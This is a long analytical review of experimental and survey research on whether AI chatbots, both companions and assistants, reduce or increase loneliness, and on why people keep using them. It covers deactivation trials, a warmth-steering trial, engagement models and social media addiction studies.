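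Other explanations are more mundane. According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, the human pairs met briefly in person before texting, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. They may have benefited from making a new acquaintance on campus, someone to sit next to in a lecture, rather than from the texting itself. De Freitas also raises the face-to-face meeting, and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, whereas the improved Jessie did remember them.

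These objections concern the comparison between Sam and a person. They matter less for the comparison between Sam and the journal, which is the one that bears on whether chatbots reduce loneliness. Sam did better than the journal on the measures closest to what a firm records. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and they were more likely to continue once the study ended. But after two weeks they were no less lonely than students who journaled.

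With about 100 students per group, this trial could also have missed a small effect, and most students were not very lonely to begin with. Li's thesis version of the study, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), calls the result initial evidence. The team also cautions that the result doesn't show chatbots make people lonelier.

### Larger and longer trials

A French trial of 12,365 adults found that chatbots made people lonelier. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that people who talked to an AI tool of their choice every day also became less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone than the control group.

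This trial could detect effects that the smaller ones would miss. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a change of 0.06 SD. The null results from the Replika and student trials are therefore compatible with the French result if the harm is small. A statistically significant effect in a trial this large may also be too small for any one person to notice.

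In the French study, one group had to talk to a chatbot about their feelings, goals and worries every day for a month, while the control group carried on as usual. The harm could therefore have come from the chatbot itself or from dwelling on those subjects daily. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might prolong rumination, but writing about one's worries in a diary every day might do the same. The student trial had a journal group for comparison, but its members wrote only one sentence about the day, which is unlikely to encourage rumination.

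At least one longer study found a benefit instead. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students without one. Findings about Replika or ChatGPT may therefore not apply to every chatbot. A chatbot's purpose may matter, although Kirk and colleagues found that making one warmer or colder did not change people's emotional health over four weeks.

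### Two weeks without ChatGPT

All of these trials measure what happens when people start using a chatbot because someone asked them to. Zhao and colleagues instead studied how assistants affect people who already rely on them, mostly for tasks. Of the 625 ChatGPT users in their deactivation experiment, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection. If ChatGPT affects these users' social lives, the reason is probably not that they treat it as a friend.

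The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific between May and July 2026. To qualify, participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and have had an account for at least a month. Software in their browsers blocked 36 AI services, for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from a phone or another computer. The researchers sent both groups five surveys during the experiment, plus short daily diaries on other days.

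| Outcome | Effect of 14 days off compared with one day (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, from surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of interactions, from daily diaries | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily diaries | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
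| Time spent working, from daily diaries | −0.05 | No (p = 0.58) |

Two weeks after the experiment ended, when people were free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly during the break or afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that deactivation significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the difference in the diaries was not significant when averaged over the two weeks. It did grow significantly, by 0.024 SD a day, or about a third of an SD over the fortnight. A growing gap is plausible, because people may need time to get back into the habit of seeing others. But a reader of the abstract would probably assume that the average had gone up too.

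### How solid is the loneliness result?

In the 14-day group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Payment probably explains the gap, since people earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. Uneven dropout could make the groups no longer comparable. If sociable people in the one-day group got bored and left, those who stayed would be lonelier than the full group, and giving up AI would look better than it is.

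Uneven dropout could have inflated the result, but it is unlikely to have created it. By a rough calculation, about 36 of the 14-day group's finishers (14%) would have dropped out at the other group's rate. For these people alone to produce a gap of 0.10 SD, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than everyone else's, which seems too much to expect. If it fell by 0.2 SD more, they would account for a little over a quarter of the effect.

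Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered plan in the main analysis. They had intended to compare loneliness at the end of the experiment, adjusting for loneliness at the start, but instead used a model that combines all five surveys. They disclosed the change, which uses more of the data. They also ran an analysis close to the planned one, weighted to correct for dropout, and describe its estimates as similar in size and direction. That is reassuring about the size of the effect, but the result may not have been statistically significant under the original plan, since the main result (p = 0.028) was not far below the usual 0.05 threshold.

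The measured effect may be too large. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Their final model could detect smaller effects, but an estimate still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result would have overestimated it by at least three quarters. But nearly a fifth of the people who finished in the 14-day group broke the rules by using AI, and the one-day group also gave up AI briefly. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually stopping.

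In the follow-up, people in the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did (0.43 SD less). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Use varied so much from person to person that the records could have missed a real difference. Still, if two weeks of abstinence changed people's reports of their AI use more than the use itself, it could also have changed their reports of loneliness more than their actual loneliness, which can't be checked against usage records.

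The result may not apply to people who were excluded from the experiment. Only about one in six of the 7,900 people screened met all the conditions, including being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who would refuse $40 may depend on ChatGPT for work or disability support, and two weeks without it could make them miserable. Or their use may have crowded out the rest of their life, in which case they would gain the most from a break. The experiment can't show which case is more common.

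An OpenAI grant funded the payments to participants. Zhao and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and the result is unfavorable to OpenAI.

Given the experiment, it is more likely than not that regular use of an assistant makes some people slightly lonelier, but the experiment doesn't yet justify much confidence in the figure of 0.10 SD. A replication by a second team, with equal payments for both groups and the original analysis, would settle most of these doubts.

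### Is heavy use a warning sign?

The break had practically the same effect on loneliness whatever people's daily use had been (a difference of 0.002 SD, p = 0.97). If time spent with an assistant caused the harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. Loneliness did fall more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109, p = 0.021). If that figure is per standard deviation of account age, as seems likely, people with accounts one standard deviation older than average became about 0.2 SD less lonely, while those with newer accounts hardly changed.

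This makes daily minutes a doubtful warning sign for assistants. Suppose a firm suggested breaks to everyone who used its assistant for more than two hours a day. The suggestion would reach a programmer who started using it last month and spends all day debugging, but not a man who has used it for 20 minutes a day for three years and no longer asks his colleagues anything. These results suggest that he would benefit more from a break than the programmer would.

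The finding also affects how to read the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier. If the extra minutes caused the loneliness, taking them away should have helped heavy users more. It didn't, which is another reason to suspect that lonely people simply talk to chatbots for longer.

The experiment does not rule out an effect from the amount of use. Everyone in it used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so there were no light users to compare with. Participants estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates would make any real pattern harder to see. The results are uncertain enough that people one standard deviation above average in daily use could have gained nearly twice as much as the average participant, or almost nothing. The researchers also did not assign account age at random. People who signed up for ChatGPT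 early may differ from later users in ways such as working alone or living far from family, and such differences could explain why a break helped them more.

None of this applies directly to companion chatbots. Nobody in the experiment gave up a companion they were attached to, and spending hours a day talking to a character is very different from debugging code.

### How all the experiments could be right

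The experiments measure loneliness at different moments and compare chatbot use with different alternatives. De Freitas and colleagues compared how people felt right after a conversation with how they had felt 15 minutes earlier. The trials lasting weeks tested whether a new habit of daily chatbot use changed how lonely people generally were. Zhao and colleagues studied what happened when people lost a habit that many had built over months or years.

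Suppose that a woman's loneliness is usually 40 out of 100 in the evening. She starts talking to a chatbot after dinner, which brings her score down to 34, but by the next evening it is back at 40. Over the following year she also begins to ask the chatbot things that she used to ask her sister, and they speak less often. Her usual score creeps up to 43. The three kinds of experiment would then give three different answers:

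- One that measures her before and after a conversation finds a 6-point drop.
- One that follows her for the first two weeks finds no change, because her evening score is still 40.
- One that takes the chatbot away at the end of the year finds that, once she is back in touch with her sister, her usual score falls by 3 points. On the scale that De Freitas and colleagues used, that is about 0.1 SD.

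Whether she is better off overall depends on how long the relief lasts. If it lasts two of her 16 waking hours, it lowers her average for the day by 0.75 points, much less than the 3 points she has lost. It would have to last eight hours to offset that loss. De Freitas and colleagues showed that the relief had gone by the next day's session, but nobody has measured when it ends.

Usage data would show a lonely user's relief but not the rest of her experience. If she opens the app in the evening, feels better by the time she closes it, and is asked for a rating, she will probably give a good one. In the app store reviews that De Freitas and colleagues collected, people who mentioned loneliness gave Replika an average of 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 from everyone else. Lonely people may just be more generous reviewers, but a few minutes of real relief should also show up in ratings.

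No experiment has followed the same people from their first conversation through a year of use to a break, so this reconciliation is a guess. The studies also used different chatbots. The 15-minute relief came from a companion with a caring personality, while the people who gave up AI had mostly used it for work and information. Companions may help people while assistants harm them, or the effect of giving up assistants may be a fluke. The French trial fits this reconciliation less well because its participants became lonelier within four weeks rather than over a year.

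### What might chatbots displace?

The sister in the example illustrates displacement, the explanation Zhao and colleagues favour. A chatbot can take up hours that people would have spent with others, as television can, or it can remove a reason for contact. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe doesn't need to ring his mother for it, and that call might have lasted half an hour and covered much more than the recipe.

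The second form fits the deactivation results better. It would explain why daily minutes made no difference, since a one-minute question can replace a long conversation and two hours of formatting spreadsheets may replace none. It would also explain why the number of interactions rose more clearly than the time people spent socialising. It might explain the role of account age too, if people gradually stop turning to each other as they find more things the assistant can do.

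People who gave up ChatGPT saw others more, and the time they spent working did not change significantly. These results don't fit the plausible argument that assistants make people less lonely by saving work time they can spend with friends. If that were happening, people who gave up ChatGPT should have worked longer and seen others less. Perhaps the time it saves goes into more work or screen time, or perhaps it doesn't save these users time.

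The participants' own accounts give displacement moderate support. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. But only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, halfway through the break also tended to be less lonely at the end. As with the surveys of voluntary use, something else could have caused both, such as happening to make a friend in the first week.

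Fréget and colleagues tested displacement more strictly by writing down opposing predictions before collecting the data. If AI conversations helped people cope and so supported their relationships, participants would eat fewer meals alone and see friends more. If AI took the place of other people, participants would eat more meals alone and see friends less, which is what happened. But the study only required brief conversations, and a few minutes with a chatbot can't take up the time of a dinner. More likely, the conversations changed how much people wanted company or how willing they were to seek it out. Rumination could have that effect, and so could flattery, since Ibrahim and colleagues found in a three-week experiment that sycophantic chatbots made dealing with other people feel like more effort.

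The evidence on companion chatbots is mostly correlational. The follow-up survey of Character.AI users found that intensive users spent less time with people, but it couldn't show which came first. Among those still using the app after a year, Zhang and colleagues found that sustained intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing (−0.06). The association was weaker and not significant for naming companionship as the main reason for use in both surveys (−0.02). That would make sense if companion chatbots displace human company mainly by taking up time. But the difference may not mean much, because the association with companionship was significant (−0.03) when the researchers identified it from users' own descriptions of their chatbots.

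Displacement also depends on how much human contact a person has to lose. First-year students and office workers usually have people around them to talk to. A widower who goes days without speaking to anyone has little contact to lose, and a few hours of relief each day might be most of what is available to him. Dunn makes this point about her own trial, suggesting that companion chatbots could be valuable for isolated older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older people talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That result alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused the improvement, and the experiments that could settle the question have mostly recruited students, online survey-takers and people with busy working lives.

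## Why would people return to something that does not help them?

The simplest answer is that people enjoy using the product at the time, or that it helps them with something a loneliness questionnaire doesn't measure, such as work.

But enjoyment and usefulness may not fully explain why people return. Research on addiction shows that people can come to want something more strongly without enjoying it more, and Kirk and colleagues found early signs of a similar pattern in their month-long chatbot trial. Economists have found that people often use social media for longer than they would choose in advance, and people may use some chatbots this way too.

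### Liking and wanting

Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure of an experience and "wanting" for the pull towards having it again. The two normally go together, but they seem to depend on different brain systems. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the origins of this view. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, produced pleasure. Berridge and others tested this in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

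Similar splits occur in people. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients who have become apathetic about food still give milkshakes normal ratings. Conversely, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may cause strong new urges in up to 45% of the Parkinson's patients who take them, sometimes leading to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, although they don't like it more than other patients do.

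Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to anything associated with the drug, so they want the drug more without liking it more. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol problem reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. If something similar happened with a chatbot, users could keep giving it good ratings even as they came to want it more.

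The theory is about drugs, and it describes only a minority of the people who try them. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Robinson and Berridge now think the theory also fits some people with behavioural addictions such as gambling, whose brains react strongly to cues like those in a casino. This falls well short of showing that a chatbot can have the same effect.

Measuring wanting is also hard outside the laboratory. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, surveyed 749 people recruited through social media and a Hungarian news site. Participants imagined doing things they admitted to overdoing, from drinking to using social media, and rated how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. People with more severe or intense habits expected to need more willpower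 but did not expect more pleasure.

This fits the theory, but the measure of wanting is close to circular, since someone who overdoes a thing will find it hard to resist. People may also be unaware of what they want. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a tiny dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both were placebos, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

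### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector to make versions of one chatbot that differed in warmth and as little else as possible. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of these layers while the model is running. The team trained theirs on examples of "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which invites a social or emotional bond.

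Before adding the vector, the researchers multiplied it by a number that set the strength of the effect. Positive numbers made the chatbot warmer, negative numbers made it colder, and zero left it unchanged. Participants talked to a version set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The underlying model was Meta's open Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters.

The team could have instructed the chatbot to be warm or cold, but a user can often undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to act differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at stronger settings than the trial used.

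Steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of settings, so its versions probably differed less in sycophancy. Still, some of the apparent effect of warmth may be an effect of flattery.

The main trial ran in spring 2025 with 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of warmth, a type of topic (emotional wellbeing or UK politics) and a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 adults had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session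 study, so comparisons between the two are weaker.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was after every conversation. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, using the weekly statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This is a reasonable sign of attachment, but sadness that something has ended is different from an urge to start again. People can feel sad at the end of a holiday simply because they enjoyed it.

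### What changed over the month

At the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the warmer versions had lost some appeal and the colder ones had gained some. But separation distress grew over the weeks among people using the warmer versions. They also ended the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. A single session had no such effect five weeks later.

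Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting. That seems a fair description of the trend, but people still found the warmer versions more engaging on the last day, so some of their interest in future companionship may reflect ordinary enjoyment. Attachment grew while enjoyment faded, but the trial did not find that people were attached to a chatbot they had stopped enjoying.

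People's mood right after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with the warmer versions, but this advantage also faded. After four weeks, the warm and cold versions did not differ in their effect on emotional health or on social health, which combined loneliness with contact with family and friends. The estimate for social health was 0.04 SD in favour of the warm versions, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10.

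Measurements of a chatbot's appeal therefore depend heavily on when they are taken. Firms typically train models on preferences collected from single interactions, when a warm manner has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models became so sociable and flattering, as GPT-4o did after an update in April 2025.

Conversation topic produced a sharper split between demand and wellbeing. People who discussed their emotional lives for a month wanted future AI companionship 7.5 points more than those who discussed politics, a larger effect than warmth had. Yet their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 SD, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers assigned topics at random, so something about the conversations caused both differences.

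The emotional conversations may not have harmed anyone, though. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotions for a month had about the same emotional health, and those who discussed politics had better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

The size of this benefit is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues report 0.09 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but an interval of this kind should have the estimate near its middle, at about 0.17. The 0.06 SD gap between the two topics fits 0.09 better, while the very small p-value fits 0.17 better, so either the estimate or the interval could be wrong. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Together, these problems make the result weak evidence that arguing with a chatbot about government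 policy is good for people.

Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this changed few of their other answers. They thought the warmer versions were more personal even when those versions had no memory.

The trial also tested behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and people were twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session. But the warmer versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones on average, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have wanted to be polite after 20 conversations. This was the only measure for which participants had to give something up, and it provides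 weaker evidence than the questionnaires that warmth strengthens attachment.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

The version set at 0.5 did best on engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship. The version set at 1 did worse, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat higher or lower than 0.5.

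Kirk and colleagues then tested 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025. Recent models averaged about 0.3 on the same scale, which is closer to 0.5 than to any other setting in the trial. Warmth had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. An AI model scored one reply to each of 100 prompts, so these figures better describe how models open a conversation than how they behave after weeks with one person. Models released since then may be warmer or colder.

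Ratings and attachment peaked at the same setting. A firm that adjusted its chatbot to get the highest user ratings would probably end up close to the version users found hardest to leave, even if nobody at the firm intended this.

### Did a quarter of people become dependent?

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. This gave four groups:

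- 45.2% came to like the chatbot more and want it more.
- 18.1% came to like it less and want it less.
- 13.8% liked it more but wanted it less, which the researchers call healthy satiation.
- 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which they call a dependency profile.

The groups behind the last figure depend on the direction of change, not its size, so a person could fit the dependency profile if her enjoyment slipped from 70 to 68 and her sadness at the end of the week rose from 5 to 8. That would hardly count as dependence in everyday language or in a clinic.

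Some people would also fit the profile by coincidence. Liking fell in 41% of participants and wanting rose in 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both. The combination was common in this trial, but the actual figure was below 28% because liking and wanting still tended to move together.

Comparing groups that received different chatbots is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more would fit the dependency profile. Together with the odds ratio they report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warmer version fit the profile, compared with 21% of those with a colder one. So most people who fit the profile with a warmer chatbot would probably have fit it with a colder one too.

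The "one in 23" estimate is also statistically fragile. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to reach significance. A test for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold.

By the same calculation, an estimated 27% of people who had emotional conversations with a warmer chatbot fitted the profile, compared with about 18% of those who had political conversations with a colder one. That is about one additional case for every 11 people. This result is much less likely to be due to chance, and emotional conversations with a warmer chatbot are closer to how people use a companion chatbot.

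It is unclear how far these findings apply to commercial products. The model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The participants were a cross-section of UK adults, most of whom did not particularly want an AI companion, and they talked to the chatbot for between about 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes over the month. People who seek out a companion and use it for longer could experience stronger effects, or they might get something from it that the average participant did not. Kirk and colleagues think that harm, where it occurs, may come from displacement, which is also the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour for Character.AI users.

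The trial also couldn't measure whether people would come back by choice, because it paid them to. Stated interest in AI companionship may not predict much about later use. Most of the Replika users who answered Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up survey had stopped using the app after the trial.

### A model of sessions that run too long

People can spend more time on a product than is good for them even when what they want hasn't changed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she may be hoping that he moves it out of reach.

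Their model treats a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to whatever is in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences to be what the user really wants. They wrote the model for social media feeds, but it also works for a chatbot if each exchange of messages counts as one item. It has four quantities:

- **Value (v)** is what an exchange is worth to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
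- **The outside option (W)** is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each exchange, that system 2 is still interested in another.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an exchange tempts system 1 into another, whatever system 2 would prefer.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps going for another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average. During the second phase the user gets nothing of value and loses what she could have been doing instead. Putting the phases together gives:

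Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, a woman might use a companion app for interactive stories. Each exchange takes a minute and is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and a minute of her ordinary evening is worth 1. With a span of 0.9, she wants 10 exchanges on average, and with a moreishness of 0.5, she gets drawn into one more. Her session lasts 11 minutes. She gains 1 from each of the 10 exchanges she wants and loses 1 on the extra one, so she is better off by 10 − 1 = 9.

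The firm then ends every reply on a cliffhanger, which raises moreishness to 0.8. She still wants only 10 exchanges but now stays for 14. Her session is 27% longer than before and worth a third less to her. The table compares this with other changes the firm could make.

| Version | Exchanges she wants | Extra exchanges | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
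| Cliffhangers (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Better stories (q = 0.923, p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Stronger cliffhangers (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even stronger cliffhangers (q = 0.9, p = 0.92) | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Cliffhangers and better stories both lead to 14-minute sessions, but the better stories are worth twice as much to the user. A firm that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues' main point is that this is true even of a firm that cares only about its users' welfare. Such a firm can still fail its users by mistakenly assuming that longer sessions mean happier users.

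In the last row, she would lose more from a session than she gained, so she stops opening the app. The firm would see time spent rise steadily with each change and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a firm can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises time on the app leaves the user with no net value.

Moreishness isn't always bad, however. A gripping story can be both more tempting and more enjoyable than a dull one. When a product becomes more tempting and more enjoyable together, users may benefit at first, until the extra time they spend on it outweighs the extra enjoyment. In practice, it is hard to know when a product has passed that point.

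The model measures value against the user's alternatives, which a chatbot might change. If the woman's friends drifted away and a minute of her ordinary evening fell from 1 to 0.5, the original version of the app would be worth 14.5 to her instead of 9. But an hour of her evening, including the time on the app, would be worth 44.5 instead of 69. She would have more reason to open the app each night even though her evenings had become worse. If the app had caused her friends to drift away, her return visits would look like evidence of its value.

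### Why open the app at all?

The model doesn't fully explain why people return to something that doesn't help them. In the model, the user knows how a typical session will go and visits only if it is worthwhile, so her visits are reliable evidence of value and only their length is misleading. If real users behaved this way, OpenAI would be right to pay more attention to whether people come back than to how long they stay. But real users may open an app on impulse or fail to foresee how long they will stay. Past use may also make them want to use it more, an effect the model leaves out.

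In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested social media use in 2020 for two things that economists associate with addiction. One is habit formation, in which using something today makes people use it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

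To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than other participants over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If habit played no part, the group's use should have returned to normal when the payments ended.

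The experiment also tested for self-control problems by giving another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Someone who already used social media as much as she wanted would have no reason to set a limit that affected her. Yet 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Their willingness to pay for limits on their own later choices is hard to explain if every visit reflects what they really want.

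People accurately predicted that cutting down during the paid weeks would leave them using the apps less afterwards. By the same logic, those who knew that payments would start in three weeks should have cut down early to make the money easier to earn, but they hardly did. People also underestimated their future use, though only by 6 minutes a day.

From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment measured less than half of this directly. The rest comes from an economic model of how habits build up over a longer period, so it depends on the model's assumptions. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that the time added by self-control problems varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100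 minutes for 13%.

People used social media more than they wanted to, but this did not make them much less happy. The group that cut its use by 56 minutes a day scored 0.09 SD higher on overall wellbeing, mostly because its members could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not significant. Allcott and colleagues point out that people can overuse a product and still get a lot of value from it. A wellbeing questionnaire could therefore miss a real self-control problem, and people with such a problem would not necessarily be better off without the product.

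### Do chatbots have the same pull?

The experiment is a good way to test for self-control problems with chatbots, but its 31% figure is for social media use. That figure may also be out of date, because short videos have become much more common since 2020. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals. Just adding a time-limit button to an app would probably have had less effect.

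Chatbots differ from social media in ways that could make overuse less likely. A feed supplies the next video automatically, whereas a chatbot usually waits for users to write something, which gives them a chance to stop. People also stay on social media partly because their friends are there, and some would prefer that the platform didn't exist. Nobody loses touch with friends by deleting ChatGPT, although an office worker might worry about falling behind colleagues who use it.

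Companion chatbots draw people back in a different way from feeds. They can greet a user by name and ask how her interview went. If attachment grows with use, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a companion could be hard to give up even without an endless supply of videos. People who use an assistant to fix code or write emails are less likely to have this problem, because they would often have chosen that use in advance.

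Direct evidence that people form habits with assistants is inconclusive. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who took the longer break reported using AI less afterwards, but the available ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm this. The social media study measured screen time directly, so its evidence of habit is stronger.

Allcott and colleagues suggest separating addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. The woman with the story app could decide in the morning whether that evening's replies should end on cliffhangers. If she tended to turn them off but kept reading past her bedtime on evenings when they were on, the extra minutes would be a sign of a self-control problem. If she left them on, her choice would give the firm better evidence that she values them than the length of her sessions does.

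## When is heavy use a sign of real benefit?

Heavy use is good evidence of benefit when people still endorse it the next day, get what they came for and keep up with the people in their lives. Usage data and loneliness questionnaires each measure only part of this. A woman may talk to a chatbot for hours because she finds it valuable, and a small average rise in loneliness among thousands of other people doesn't show that she is mistaken.

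### The case for trusting users

Adults often make choices that leave them lonelier. Someone who moves to a new city for a job, or spends a year writing a novel, may see her friends less and score worse on a loneliness scale. Few people would say she chose badly, because company is only one of the things she cares about. A chatbot can comfort a user at three in the morning, tell her a story she enjoys or help her write a letter to her landlord, and the UCLA Loneliness Scale doesn't measure any of these.

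The measured harms are also small. If regular use of an assistant does make people 0.1 SD lonelier, someone who gets an hour of useful help from it every day might reasonably accept that. Researchers' estimates of the harm don't settle how much it should matter to her.

Even when adults are wrong about whether a product benefits them, they are entitled to spend their own time badly, so long as they don't seriously harm anyone else. A lower average score on a wellbeing questionnaire does not justify overriding their choice. The harm to users should be serious, they should be unaware of it or unable to act on it, and a milder step, such as telling them about it, should not be enough.

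This argument is weaker for people who don't endorse their own use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three patterns among people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots: escapist role-play, companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people are drawn in by the pursuit of information. If we trust these people's judgement, we should believe them when they say they want to stop.

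The argument is also stronger against removing a product than against changing its design. A firm has to choose some design, and opening an app for its stories doesn't show that a user wants cliffhangers. But the distinction doesn't hold if users experience a new design as the loss of the old product, as many did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

### Students who credited Replika with saving their lives

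The most striking claim of benefit for a companion chatbot comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. The researchers recruited them in late 2021 by emailing randomly chosen Replika users. Participants had to be adults who had used it for more than a month, and they received a $20 gift card.

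Thirty of the survey's respondents, or 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract describes this as halting "suicidal ideation", meaning suicidal thoughts, which is a different claim. Most people who have such thoughts never attempt suicide, so some of the thirty might not have attempted it even without the app. The survey had no control group, and respondents can't know what they would have done otherwise.

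The sample probably favours Replika too. Students who felt worse after talking to it had good reason to quit within the first month, which would have made them ineligible for the study. But the researchers did not ask about suicide directly, so the number of people who felt the app had protected them may be higher than thirty.

If Replika did help, its companionship may not be the only reason. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic conversations, and the app immediately referred people to a crisis line if they used words associated with suicide. A companion without these features might not have the same effect.

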